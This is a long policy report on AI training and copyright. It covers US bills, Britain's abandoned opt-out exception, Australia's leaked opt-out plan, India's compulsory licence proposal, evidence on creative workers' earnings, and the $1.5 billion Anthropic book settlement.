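| TRAIN Act | Developers must show copyright holders records of whether they used their work | No | Introduced in the Senate in July 2025 and the House in January 2026 |
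| COPIED Act | Nobody may strip labels recording a work's origin, or train on labelled works without consent | Yes, for labelled works | Introduced in the Senate in April 2025 |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Companies need express consent to train on copyrighted works or personal data | Yes | Introduced in the Senate in July 2025 |
| Senator Blackburn's draft | Companies become liable for training on copyrighted works, as part of a broad AI law | Yes | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
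| NO FAKES Act | People control digital replicas of their voice and likeness | No | Introduced in both chambers in April 2025 |

An author must know that her work was copied before she can sue and a court can consider fair use. The TRAIN Act would help her find out. If she believed in good faith that a developer had used her books, she could get a subpoena for its training records through a court clerk. If the developer refused to comply, courts would presume that it had copied her books. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the bill, and the Authors Guild and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA support it. The bill arguably respects the framework, because judges would still decide whether the copying was fair. But they would have many more cases, which gives developers a reason to oppose it.

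The COPIED Act would have the government develop standards for labels that record where a work came from. The owner of a labelled work could then sue anyone who removed the label or trained on the work without consent, but would still have to find out who had removed the label. This resembles the European opt-out, except that removing a label would be illegal.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would let people sue a company that used their copyrighted work or personal data without their express prior consent. This would help both novelists and patients whose medical details had ended up in a training set, but developers would have to find an enormous number of people and ask their permission. The two senators also sponsor a bill for a federal programme to assess dangerous AI systems, so their concern about catastrophe has not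 stopped them from working on copyright.

Marsha Blackburn published her draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, two days before the White House framework. Despite its name, it opposes Trump's position on training. According to Giella, it would impose civil liability for training on some or all copyrighted material, as the COPIED Act and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would. Her draft offers creators much more than the later bills on frontier models do.

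The NO FAKES Act would address unauthorised AI imitations of a singer's voice, which copyright law mostly does not cover because copyright can protect a song but not the sound of a voice. The bill would let the singer or her heirs sue people who distribute an imitation, and would require platforms to remove it after a complaint. It includes exceptions for uses such as news and parody, but critics worry that platforms would remove lawful parodies to be safe.

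This bill probably has the best political prospects of the five. OpenAI and YouTube have endorsed it, and the administration wants a federal law on replicas. Developers can accept it more easily than a rule on training because it restricts how people use a finished model and does not limit the data available for training.

### Whether Congress should wait

Supporters of waiting can argue that the early cases have clarified the issues. Alsup distinguished training from keeping a pirated library, and the Third Circuit distinguished a search tool from generative AI. Stein's case may show how often a chatbot reproduces newspaper articles in ordinary use. If Congress had legislated in 2023, it would have drawn these lines before it knew the facts. Courts have also managed to apply fair use to earlier inventions, including video recorders and Google Books. Sag also argues that compulsory licences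 may be practical for millions of rights but not for billions.

The courts are slow, however. Thomson Reuters sued ROSS in 2020 and won the appeal in 2026, after ROSS had closed. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, but the two sides' requests for a ruling without a trial were not due until September 2026, and the loser can then appeal. An illustrator may not be able to afford a lawsuit, and if she waits to see how the big cases end, she may be too late to sue over the first copying of her work, because owners generally have three years to bring a copyright claim.

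Judges also cannot provide some of what creators want, such as a levy, an antitrust exemption for authors or a rule that every developer publish its training data. They can only award damages and forbid further copying. If appeal courts in New York and California disagree about dilution, the same training could be lawful in one state and unlawful in the other until the Supreme Court or Congress settles it.

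The case for Congress to wait is strongest on whether training is fair use, because pending lawsuits will produce evidence on that question. The case is weaker on disclosure and digital replicas, because no fair use ruling will give an author a general right to see training records or a singer a federal right in her voice, so Congress gains little by delaying those bills.

The first appellate ruling on generative AI could also change who wants Congress to act. If publishers win, developers will have a strong reason to seek a statute that permits training, and publishers could demand payment in return. If developers win, publishers will need Congress more but have less to offer in exchange.

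## Why did Britain retreat from a copyright opt-out, and why did Australia take one up?

Neither Britain nor Australia has a broad fair use doctrine that could excuse the copying involved in AI training, so their governments cannot leave the question to judges as easily as the US government can. In December 2024 Britain proposed a copyright exception with an opt-out, much like the European Union's, but by March 2026 it no longer preferred that plan. Australia ruled out an exception in October 2025, but by September 2026 it was consulting on opt-out schemes. Neither country had changed its law by early December 2026, so they differed only in what their ministers were prepared to consider.

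### Four options and 11,520 replies

The British consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers offered four options and preferred a copyright exception that would cover commercial training but let rights holders opt out. In return, developers would have to be more open about what they had used.

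The government received 11,520 replies, 10,110 of them through its consultation website. In December 2025, ministers published a progress statement showing how much support each option had among the website replies.

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Leave the law as it is | 7% |
| Require a licence in all cases | 88% |
| Broad exception without an opt-out | 0.5% |
| Exception with an opt-out and transparency measures (the government's preference) | 3% |

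Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) also reports the 3 per cent figure, which amounts to about 300 replies. Most respondents were rights holders or worked in the creative industries, and many repeated or adapted campaigners' template letters. The percentages therefore reflect how well creators had organised rather than British public opinion.

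Some AI developers and researchers also criticised the opt-out. They told the government that it would be stricter than the rules in competing countries, so it would not make Britain an attractive place to train models. Since creators thought the plan gave away too much, ministers were left with few allies.

### Five defeats in the House of Lords

While the consultation was open, creators' supporters also tried to use the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which the government had written to deal with matters such as digital identity and data sharing, not AI training. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments requiring AI developers to disclose whose work they had used. Disclosure would have helped authors sue or sell licences, though the amendments did not forbid the opt-out.

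The Lords backed Kidron five times in 2025:

| Date | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 145 | 126 |
| 12 May | 272 | 125 |
| 19 May | 289 | 118 |
| 2 June | 242 | 116 |
| 4 June | 221 | 116 |

The government used its large majority in the House of Commons to remove the duty each time. In May it argued that the duty would cost public money, a matter on which the Lords by convention give way. Kidron then proposed different wording.

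The Lords are unelected and usually yield to the Commons, but they had unusual leverage over this bill. The Commons can normally pass a bill without the Lords' consent after about a year. That procedure does not apply to bills that begin in the Lords, as this one did, so the government needed their agreement to pass it.

The Lords gave way on 11 June without winning the duty. In exchange, the government accepted a deadline of 18 March 2026 for publishing an economic assessment of the four options and a wider report on copyright, according to Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright* (2026).

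By then, musicians including Paul McCartney and Elton John had joined the campaign against the opt-out, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

### What changed on 18 March 2026

The government published both documents on the last day allowed. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", Computer Weekly reported. In a written statement summarised in SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* (2026), she acknowledged that most of the creative industries had overwhelmingly rejected the opt-out.

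In the report, the UK government gave other reasons for its change of mind. It had "limited and uncertain evidence" on how copyright affects AI in Britain, and it did not know whether a looser law would attract much investment or how much that investment would benefit the country. It also wanted to see how lawsuits, foreign transparency rules and the licensing market developed. It thought that most training would probably take place in the countries with the loosest rules, and that a British exception would not necessarily change that.

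All the options remained open, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), so IBTimes UK goes too far in saying that Britain "scrapped" the exemption. Most creators had asked the government to strengthen the law on licences and require developers to disclose their training data. It did neither, and planned instead to develop best practice on transparency and leave the licensing market alone for the time being.

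In the report, the government did promise to explore a new right over digital replicas and to work with industry on labelling AI-made content. It also proposed ending the copyright protection that Britain has given since 1988 to works a computer generates without a human author.

The Lords' Communications and Digital Committee, which had run its own inquiry, welcomed the retreat. Its chair, Barbara Keeley, thought an opt-out would have been unworkable and unfair to individual rights holders (Currier, 2026, *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report*).

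### Who was in charge by October

In August the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science & Trade answered Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which had more than 10,000 signatures and called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government was still considering such a duty, among other approaches, as part of a review of how creators can control their work online.

The reorganisation left Parliament unsure whom to ask. On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons culture and media committee, wrote to Ian Murray, the minister for creative industries, to ask which minister and department now had lead responsibility for AI and copyright (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). The culture department had said only that it would work with others.

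Dinenage also asked when the government would consult on digital replicas, which it had planned to do in the summer. She asked how far it had got in setting up a taskforce on labelling, and whether the taskforce's interim report would still appear in the autumn. An actor whose voice a company imitates without permission had therefore gained nothing yet from the March report, even though replicas were among its less contentious subjects. Consultation respondents had shown some support for stronger protection but disagreed about its form.

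### Australia rules out an exception

Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, suggested a copyright exception for text and data mining in 2025, before Britain had given up on one. The newsletter writer Lovelace calls the idea deeply controversial and short-lived. According to *Watchdog backs copyright licensing for Australian AI* (Lagonsin, 2026), the commission's final report favoured licensing instead and advised the government to monitor the market.

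In October 2025 Australian Attorney-General Michelle Rowland ruled out a copyright exception. In *Albanese Government to ensure Australia is prepared for future copyright challenges*, she said an exception would let developers use creators' work "for free and without permission". She later said she was "extremely proud" of the announcement, IT Brief Australia reported. The government repeated its refusal in April 2026 in its response to a Senate inquiry, reproduced in the Copyright Agency's *Government response to Senate Adopting AI inquiry* (2026).

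But Rowland had not ruled out every scheme that would let companies train without asking each creator. At the same time, she asked an advisory group to consider paid collective licences. Milicevic and Giles (2025), in *Copyright and AI*, list three possible models:

- Under a statutory licence, the law permits the copying and the developer pays.
- Under a collective licence, a collecting society negotiates for many rights holders at once.
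- Under voluntary licensing, each owner decides whether to sell and at what price.

A statutory licence would meet the objection that companies get the work for free, but not the objection that they use it without permission.

### Data centres for a change in the law

In late June 2026 the office of David Pocock, an independent senator, received a tip about an industry proposal. AI companies would bring at least A$50 billion of data centre investment and pay into a fund for creators if Australia let them train on copyrighted works. Pocock called it the "ultimate dirty deal", according to the Nelson Meers Foundation's *AI companies want to water down Australia's copyright laws*.

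The fund was supposedly worth A$350 million a year. Lovelace gives the same sum but doesn't say it was annual. Over ten years, annual payments would total A$3.5 billion, while a single payment would be A$350 million.

Anthropic's position is also unclear. *Australia AI copyright fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) includes it among the companies offering billions for a special rule on training, and reports that the governing Labor party was split. *AI companies' pitch of creatives-focused fund faces pushback in copyright law impasse* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted to be able to train legally in Australia before its stock exchange listing. But *No free pass for AI*, by the law firm Hamilton Locke, says Anthropic had not sought an exemption. According to the firm, Anthropic's complaint was that it could not efficiently find and pay the many smaller rights holders.

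That complaint has some force. If a developer wanted 500,000 Australian websites in its training data, and each negotiation cost A$200 in staff time, the negotiations would cost A$100 million before any payments to owners. A collecting society could replace them with one contract, but only if it could license the work of owners who had never joined it.

Creators had begun to organise before Pocock spoke. The International Publishers Association's *Australian creative industries push back against proposed changes to copyright law* describes an open letter and a week of meetings in Canberra. Writers and musicians, including the novelist Anna Funder and the singer Mahalia Barnes, rallied at Parliament House on 1 July with representatives of the recording, publishing and songwriting industries. Lucy Hayward of the Australian Society of Authors accused technology companies of offering "chump change",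 according to ArtistDirect's *Australian Creatives Rally at Parliament House to Push AI Licensing Reforms* (2026).

Two weeks later Prime Minister Anthony Albanese seemed to settle the matter in the creators' favour. He promised that no company would use Australian work to train AI without the artist's control, including over its price. "Anything less, is theft," he said. In the same speech he announced mandatory national standards for AI and an Office of AI in his department to coordinate them. The planned framework covers education, employment, energy, copyright and defence. Hamilton Locke expected draft legislation in early 2027.

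### The plan in the slides

On 15 September Pocock tabled screenshots of confidential government proposals in the Senate, under the title "AI on Australian Terms". Information Age's *Government's secret AI copyright proposals exposed* (2026) describes two alternatives. In one, a company that had made financial deals with enough rights companies could train AI on any other Australian material whose owner had not protected it. In the other, a company would sign deals with industry bodies and collecting societies, which could license the work of everyone in their industry, including non-members.

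Under either plan, creators who wanted to refuse would have to "digitally protect" their work. An illustrator might belong to no society and show her drawings on an open website. If a developer had made enough deals with large picture agencies, it could train on her drawings and might owe her nothing. If it had to deal with a society for illustrators, the society would agree a price on her behalf, and she might get a share. Either way, she would control the price, as Albanese had promised, only if she had first protected her drawings.

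Michaelia Cash, the opposition's spokeswoman on legal affairs, called the plan "a text and data mining exception with an opt-out bolted on". Her description was accurate about permission but left out payment. The slides listed "compensation" as a principle, and both alternatives required companies to make deals with some rights holders, whereas Britain's preferred option had allowed training without any payment. The Australian plan was therefore less generous to developers, though the difference might be small for an illustrator not represented by a collecting society.

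Labor replied that it was still consulting and wanted creators to have control and compensation. Days later, ministers met executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, a move the media workers' union criticised, according to VicNews' *Opt in to opt out?* (2026).

Rights holders abroad also objected, perhaps because they feared other countries would copy Australia. The News Media Alliance (2026) and other groups argued in a letter that the plan would destroy the growing market for voluntary licences and that opt-outs had not worked in Europe. All 23 members of a British coalition signed another letter, according to the Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026). The Digital Creators Coalition (2026) said the proposals would break Australia's treaty obligations, a claim that is hard to judge until the government publishes a bill.

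### What Australia had decided by December

Australia's Parliament had set up a joint committee on AI on 20 August, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic told the committee that the government appeared to be considering "some sort of conditional approval", close to a statutory permission with conditions attached. The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026), from a think tank that opposes the change, quotes that remark, along with a warning from Rod Sims, a former head of the competition regulator, that Australia could become a copyright "tax haven" for AI companies.

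The committee reported on 24 November. It asked the government to make it "easier and fairer" for creators to be paid when companies train language models in Australia, with strong penalties for those that do not comply. It also recommended transparency about training data and protection against AI-made likenesses. But Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators' work*, points out that the committee did not explain how a payment scheme would work. The committee also wanted Australia to remain attractive to AI investors.

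Cedar News' *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026) reports that the Coalition, the main opposition, supported a new way of paying artists, while the music industry still opposed any change. The Coalition may not have accepted the opt-out that Cash attacked in September, because the committee's recommendation leaves open whether creators could refuse. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters, titled its response *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence*.

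Creators may sue before the government acts. On 20 November the firm Shine Lawyers began investigating a possible class action against developers including OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic. Bansal sees a conflict between a class action and a payment scheme, because the scheme assumes that companies may train on creators' work if they pay, while the class action argues that they should not have done so without consent.

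### Which differences explain the results

| | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Organised creators | Thousands of replies, many from templates | Rally, open letter and petition |
| Famous advocates | Paul McCartney, Elton John | Anna Funder, Mahalia Barnes and others |
| Upper house | Delayed a bill until ministers accepted a deadline | Exposed the plan; has had no bill to vote on |
| Hoped-for investment | Ministers found the evidence uncertain | Companies linked spending to a change in the law |
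| Lead department | Technology, until a reorganisation in 2026 | Attorney-General's, with the prime minister's department coordinating since July |

Creators in both countries were well organised and had celebrity support, so neither factor can explain why the governments moved in opposite directions. There is no evidence that fame swayed ministers, although Paul McCartney and Elton John are far more famous than the Australian advocates. Australian creators were also most visible in July, two months before the opt-out plan became public.

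The House of Lords probably affected the British result. Americans sent the White House thousands of comments on copyright in 2025, and its AI Action Plan ignored them. British creators sent their government a similar number of replies, but they had allies in the Lords who could delay a bill ministers wanted. The Lords' five votes forced the government to study the economic case for its plan and publish the results by a fixed date. The votes did not dictate the study's conclusions, and ministers might have dropped such an unpopular option anyway.

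Australia's Senate has more formal power than the Lords, because it is elected and can reject a government bill outright. Labor has no Senate majority and the Greens have attacked the plan, so the government may need the Coalition's votes. An upper house's power to delay legislation therefore cannot by itself explain why Britain retreated from an opt-out and Australia took one up. Australian ministers had only presented the plan in confidential slides, and the Senate may yet block an opt-out if they put one in a bill.

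The best-supported explanation for Australia's change is that the government hoped to attract investment. The companies' offer became public in June, after the repeated refusals and before the September plan. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, spoke of a "stalemate" that needed government leadership, and the Office of AI aims to "unlock AI training in Australia". OpenAI's head of global policy, Ann O'Leary, reportedly told The Australian that the company "isn't ready" to discuss training there until it gets past the copyright barriers. The economic advice is a less likely cause, because the Productivity Commission had dropped the idea of an exception months earlier.

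The companies' offer may be worth less than it appears. Dean Ormston, who runs APRA AMCOS, argued that money conditional on rewriting a country's property law "is not investment". Companies have also signed data centre deals without a change in the law. In 2025, OpenAI agreed to become the first big customer of an Australian data centre. Anthropic signed its first Australian deal in September 2026, reportedly for part of a A$32 billion site that still needed council approval. Unless the law changes, Information Age expects Anthropic to use the site to run its Claude models, not to train them. Copyright law seems to affect what companies use Australian data centres for more than whether they rent them.

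British ministers also hoped for investment, but they had less reason to think it depended on copyright. In September 2025, American technology companies promised to invest £31 billion in Britain while the government was still undecided about the law. Six months later, the government admitted it could not tell how much a new exception would add. This fits the view that an opt-out becomes attractive when ministers believe they can exchange it for something definite.

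The choice of lead department explains little in Britain, because the technology department was responsible for both the proposal and the retreat, although Kendall replaced Peter Kyle as its head in between. The reorganisation that confused Dinenage came after March, so it explains at most the delay since then.

The timing in Australia is more suggestive. Rowland's department, which deals with copyright as a legal matter, announced the refusal. The opt-out plan emerged two months after Albanese gave his own department the job of coordinating AI policy alongside energy, employment and defence. But Rowland was still running the copyright consultation in July, and Information Age attributes the slides only to the government, so they could have come from her officials.

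Concern about catastrophic risk does not seem to have displaced creators' interests in either country. In Australia, Albanese announced mandatory protections for AI safety and security on 10 November, and two weeks later the joint committee called for both an AI safety regulator and payment for creators, according to Gupta (2026), in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The main pressure against creators came from the competition for data centres.

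### India's compulsory licence

India has considered a scheme that would give creators a right to payment but no right to refuse. In December 2025 a commerce ministry committee published a working paper that proposed a single compulsory licence for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and those that sold their models would pay a share of their revenue as royalties to a central body, which would distribute the money. Nasscom, India's technology industry association, dissented and asked for an exception with an opt-out. The ministry took comments on the proposal into early 2026. Under the scheme, an illustrator would not have to protect her drawings and would be paid even if she belonged to no collecting society, but she could not keep them out of a model that she feared would replace her. British ministers never offered such a scheme. Australia's statutory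 licensing model comes closest to it, and the leaked plan differs mainly in letting her refuse if she protects her work in time.

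## What have these choices meant for people who live by creative work?

An illustrator loses work when a magazine replaces her with an image generator, whatever the copyright law. Policy determines matters such as whether the generator's developer needed her permission to train on her drawings, whether it owed her a fee, and whether she can find out that it used them. Researchers know much more about the effects of AI itself than about the effects of policy.

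Policy has changed too little to have had clear effects on creative workers. Britain and Australia had not amended their copyright law by December 2026, and American courts had not settled whether training is lawful. AI models can also be trained in one country and used in another. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an economic assessment of its four options, reports no known frontier model training in British data centres. British illustrators therefore compete with models trained abroad, and a stricter British law on training might not change their incomes unless it also covered imported models. To isolate the effect of policy, researchers would need to compare similar creators who face the same AI models under different rules.

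### Fewer online jobs for writers, translators and illustrators

Online freelance marketplaces give the earliest evidence, because clients post small jobs there every day and can stop at any time. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied almost 1.4 million job posts on one large marketplace. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, summarises their results. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for easily automated writing and coding had fallen by 21 per cent relative to posts for manual work. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators came out. Posts for writing alone fell by 30 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*.

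These falls are relative to other work. If posts for manual work rose from 100 to 110 while writing posts fell from 100 to 77, the relative fall would be 30 per cent.

Earnings fell by less than job posts did. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, Xiang Hui and a co-author report that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI had 2 per cent fewer contracts and 5 per cent lower earnings after new AI tools came out in 2022. Many posts never lead to a contract, and a freelancer who loses one kind of work can look for another. Experience did not protect people. INFORMS, which published Hui's research, presents top earners as the worst hit in its announcement *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), though *From Producing to Validating* (2026) calls the evidence for that only suggestive.

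Demand for translation also fell, most sharply for short jobs, according to a research review in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025). *AI and jobs* (2025), another review, reports that translators' earnings declined while their prices barely moved, which suggests that the decline came more from losing work than from cutting rates.

The decline seems to have continued. The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs* cites an analysis of 2.2 million posts on the marketplace Upwork, in which posts for writing work fell by 32 per cent in 2025 and those for translation by 20 per cent. But posts for legal, data science and sales work also fell, by 6 to 14 per cent, so a general slump may explain part of the drop. Data from these marketplaces also reveal little about novelists with publishers or violinists in orchestras.

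### A marketplace that let in AI images

Goldberg and Lam (2025) could separate AI's effects from those of other causes more clearly in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*. They studied a large marketplace for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022, the marketplace announced that artists could sell AI-made images if they labelled them. It kept some markets closed to AI, such as those for images containing brand names, because of legal concerns.

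Goldberg and Lam compared changes in open markets with those in closed ones. If, for example, sales of images made without AI fell from 100 to 75 in open markets but rose from 100 to 103 in closed ones, the estimated effect of AI would be −28 per cent. The most recent estimates are in Goldberg's *Generative AI & Creative Goods* (2026).

| Outcome | Estimated effect of letting in AI images |
|---|---|
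| Images produced | +136% |
| Active artists | +47% |
| Images produced without AI | −15% |
| Active artists working without AI | −29% |
| Total sales | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −28% |

Buyers and the marketplace gained, and so did many artists who took up AI. Artists who did not take it up lost more than a quarter of their sales as a group. They receive 33 per cent of the net price of each licence, and the marketplace sets the prices, so they could not charge more to make up the loss. The estimates have changed considerably between versions, and the 2025 version put the rise in total sales at only 39 per cent. The estimates may also overstate the harm if artists moved their work into the closed markets. Both versions, however, found that AI images took sales from other images.

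The marketplace also offers some rare evidence that legal rules matter. To sell a picture of a recognisable person, an artist needs that person's signed release, which may be harder to get for an AI-made likeness. Fewer non-AI artists left the markets for pictures of people than left other markets. Goldberg and Lam think the releases may have helped, but AI may simply have been worse at making pictures of people.

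### What statistics and surveys add

Official US statistics show smaller changes. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists* (Makridis, 2025) used data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations more and less exposed to generative AI. It found little sign of lower earnings in the more exposed occupations through 2023, though in some comparisons their employment grew more slowly that year.

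In Britain, creative jobs fell by 0.4 per cent, from 2,419,000 in 2023 to 2,409,000 in 2024, according to Bristol Creative Industries (2025). Self-employed jobs rose by 21,000, and jobs in music, performing and visual arts rose by 24,000.

But the job figures still count a musician who loses half her bookings as one job, and DCMS, the culture department, acknowledges that official British earnings figures leave out the self-employed. Creative PEC's *Creative Freelancers Policy Brief* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of artists, 84 per cent of actors and 83 per cent of musicians are self-employed, so the earnings figures omit most people in these occupations. The statistics regulator also suspended the job figures' accreditation in August 2025, according to a notice in DCMS's *Economic Estimates*.

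Evidence from job adverts is more encouraging. *Demand for Creativity and AI Skills in the Post-ChatGPT Labour Market*, by Wang, Baksy and colleagues, analysed 168 million British adverts from 2016 to 2024. Co-author Hasan Bakhshi told Newcastle University (2025) that AI's net effect on demand for creative skills had so far been positive. However, employers want creative skills in many jobs outside the arts, and few job adverts are for work such as writing novels or painting portraits.

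Creators' own accounts are much bleaker. In a January 2024 survey of about 800 members of Britain's Society of Authors, 36 per cent of translators and 26 per cent of illustrators said they had lost work to AI. In a survey by the Institute for the Future of Work and Cambridge University, 39 per cent of novelists said AI had already reduced their income, and 51 per cent expected it to replace them entirely.

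*Brave New World?*, a January 2026 report, combines surveys by five British creators' organisations. According to CoSTAR Foresight Lab's *AI in the Screen Sector* (2026), 57 per cent of authors said AI had made their career unsustainable, and 58 per cent of photographers had lost assignments to it by February 2025. The organisations were campaigning for compulsory consent and payment, as The Stage's *On the brink* explains. People who have lost work also have more reason to answer such surveys, and the percentages count anyone who reported a loss, however small.

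Evidence on musicians and performers is thinner. Queen Mary University of London's *Action needed to protect our creative future* describes "profound impacts" on creative workers. It is based on a study of 335 freelancers, conducted with four unions, including the Musicians' Union and the actors' union Equity. The study provides useful testimony, but it can't show how much musicians in general have lost.

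### Forecasts of lost revenue

In 2024, CISAC, an international confederation of collecting societies, paid the consultancy PMP Strategy to produce the best-known forecast for musicians. PMP expected AI to put 24 per cent of music creators' revenue and 21 per cent of film and television creators' revenue at risk by 2028. It estimated their combined losses over five years at €22 billion.

CISAC's members collected about €14 billion for creators in 2024, more than the year before. The forecast could still be right, because collections might have grown faster without AI and most of the predicted losses were still to come. Collections also exclude fees for commissioned work, such as music written for an advertisement, which a client could replace with AI more easily than a famous song.

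### Creators who gain from AI

In December 2025, 43 per cent of creative businesses in Britain used AI, compared with 25 per cent of all businesses, according to the UK government. Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025) reports, based on Upwork's data, that many workers use AI to win more work and raise their pay. Upwork (2026) later found that AI increased the value of work that depends on judgement while putting pressure on routine tasks. Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work* describes creators who compare their ideas with AI output and start again if AI produces the same idea. Upwork and Adobe sell AI products, so they have an interest in hopeful findings.

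AI may help one creator without helping all of them. A copywriter who doubles her output with AI can earn more if her rivals do not follow. If they all double their output and clients want no more text than before, there is only enough work for half of them, or for all of them at half their hours. *From Producing to Validating* warns that freelancers under pressure to survive may check AI's work instead of developing their own skills.

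### Who gets paid in licensing deals

Uncertainty about the law gives AI developers and publishers a reason to make deals. The developer avoids a lawsuit it might lose, and the publisher gets paid for a right it might turn out not to have. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Universal Music settled its lawsuit against the AI music company Udio in October 2025 and licensed its music for a new service. Warner Music made similar agreements with Udio and its rival Suno the next month. In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI.

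The UK government cites research that counted about 14 major deals in 2024 involving content companies with British parent companies, all with just four American AI companies. Most reported deals involve large rights holders, and officials found that it is often unclear whether freelancers receive any of the money.

In 2024, HarperCollins let its authors choose whether to license their books for AI training. An AI company would reportedly pay $5,000 to train on a book for three years, and an author who agreed would get half. Staff journalists rarely have that choice, because their employers usually own the copyright in their articles.

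### $1.5 billion for pirated books

The largest payment so far came from a lawsuit over piracy. Judge Alsup ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use but keeping a pirated library was not. He let authors and publishers sue Anthropic as a group over the piracy alone, and the company settled before trial for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026).

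Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reproduces the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation of the payment per book.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Settlement fund | $1,500,000,000 |
| Lawyers' fees | −$101,561,111 |
| Expenses already paid | −$2,635,197 |
| Reserve for future expenses | −$18,220,000 |
| Awards to the three named plaintiffs | −$45,000 |
| Left for rights holders | $1,377,538,692 |
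| Share for each of 440,490 claimed books | $3,127 |

For most books with a current publisher, the author and publisher split the money equally by default, so the author would get about $1,564. Two co-authors would get $782 each. An author who self-published or has regained her rights keeps the whole amount. Textbooks have no default split. Sage Publishing told its authors it believed their share should match their royalty rate of 10 per cent, or about $313 a book, according to Publishers Weekly's *Sage Publishing Agrees to Send New Email to Authors*. An association of textbook authors called that message misleading, and Sage agreed to send another.

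Publishers with long lists gain the most from the Anthropic copyright settlement. Writer Beware estimates that Bloomsbury could receive about $21 million as its half of the payments for 14,087 titles, whereas a novelist with five eligible books would get about $7,800. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), some publishers claimed the full payment for certain books, and several later told the settlement's administrator that this was a mistake.

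The first instalment of $2,203.56 a book, roughly 70 per cent, was due in the week of 23 November. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the rest depends on a final deposit, which Anthropic owes within 30 days of its stock market listing that month.

The settlement covers only books from two pirate libraries, and Anthropic's payment did not buy a licence to train. The company stated that it had used neither library to train any language model it had released commercially. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer that bought the same books and trained on them would owe the authors nothing more. The authors nevertheless gave up claims over Anthropic's copying of their listed books for AI up to August 2025. They kept the right to sue over its later conduct and its models' output.

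A rule that Congress wrote long before anyone trained a chatbot decided who could share in the money. A book had to have been registered with the US Copyright Office in time to qualify for statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, many of them duplicates, but only 482,460 works qualified. Authors whose publishers had failed to register their books got nothing from the fund, though Macmillan offered to compensate its own authors. Many foreign authors probably missed out too, since most countries do not require registration.

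### Who would gain and who would pay

British officials put no monetary value on their four options for copyright. The table summarises their judgements and adds a levy, which they did not assess.

| Option | Who would probably gain | Who would probably bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Current British law | Large rights holders with private archives to license | Creators who cannot afford to enforce their rights; developers that want to train in Britain |
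| Licence in every case, even for imported models | Rights holders, especially large ones | Developers, especially small ones; users, if companies withhold their models |
| Exception with an opt-out | Developers; rights holders who can opt out effectively | Creators whose work remains exposed |
| Open exception | Developers and many users | Creators, who could sell fewer licences |
| Levy on AI revenue | Creators too small to negotiate; developers that avoid thousands of negotiations | Companies that sell AI, and perhaps their customers; creators who would rather refuse |

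Officials expected small creators to benefit proportionately less than large companies even from compulsory licensing, because it would not reduce the cost of negotiating. Suppose each negotiation costs £500 and a licence pays £1 a picture. An agency with 100,000 pictures would make £99,500, while a photographer with 300 would lose £200. Collective licensing could spread the cost among many creators. In her House of Commons letter in October, Caroline Dinenage asked ministers what they were doing to support it for small creators.

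Studies on each side count different losses. Biga, funded by Meta, counts the economic growth that Europe would lose if copyright slowed AI. PMP's forecast for CISAC counts the income that creators would lose to AI. Biga also warns that compulsory fees could eventually leave creators with less by weakening the industry that would pay them, and argues that copyright can still protect them when a model's output copies their work. The stock-image evidence weakens that last argument, because artists can lose sales to AI pictures that do not copy theirs.

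*Is GenAI Content Creation Fair Use?*, the Marketing Science Institute's summary of research by Goldberg and Lam, suggests that copyright payments could compensate creators and reduce competition from AI images by making them more expensive to produce. Modest payments would probably do little to reduce that competition. The UK government estimates that the world market for training data was worth £2.2 billion in 2024, about 1 per cent of investment in AI, so even doubling data costs might barely change the price of an image. Creators would still be paid, but many clients would keep using AI.

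### Replicas under contracts and under law

American actors won protection against digital replicas through a 118-day strike by their union, SAG-AFTRA, in 2023. The resulting contract requires studios to get an actor's consent before they make or use a replica of her. If the replica appears in scenes that she would otherwise have filmed, the studio must pay her daily rate for each day of filming saved. Video game performers won similar rights to consent and pay in 2025, after a strike of almost eleven months.

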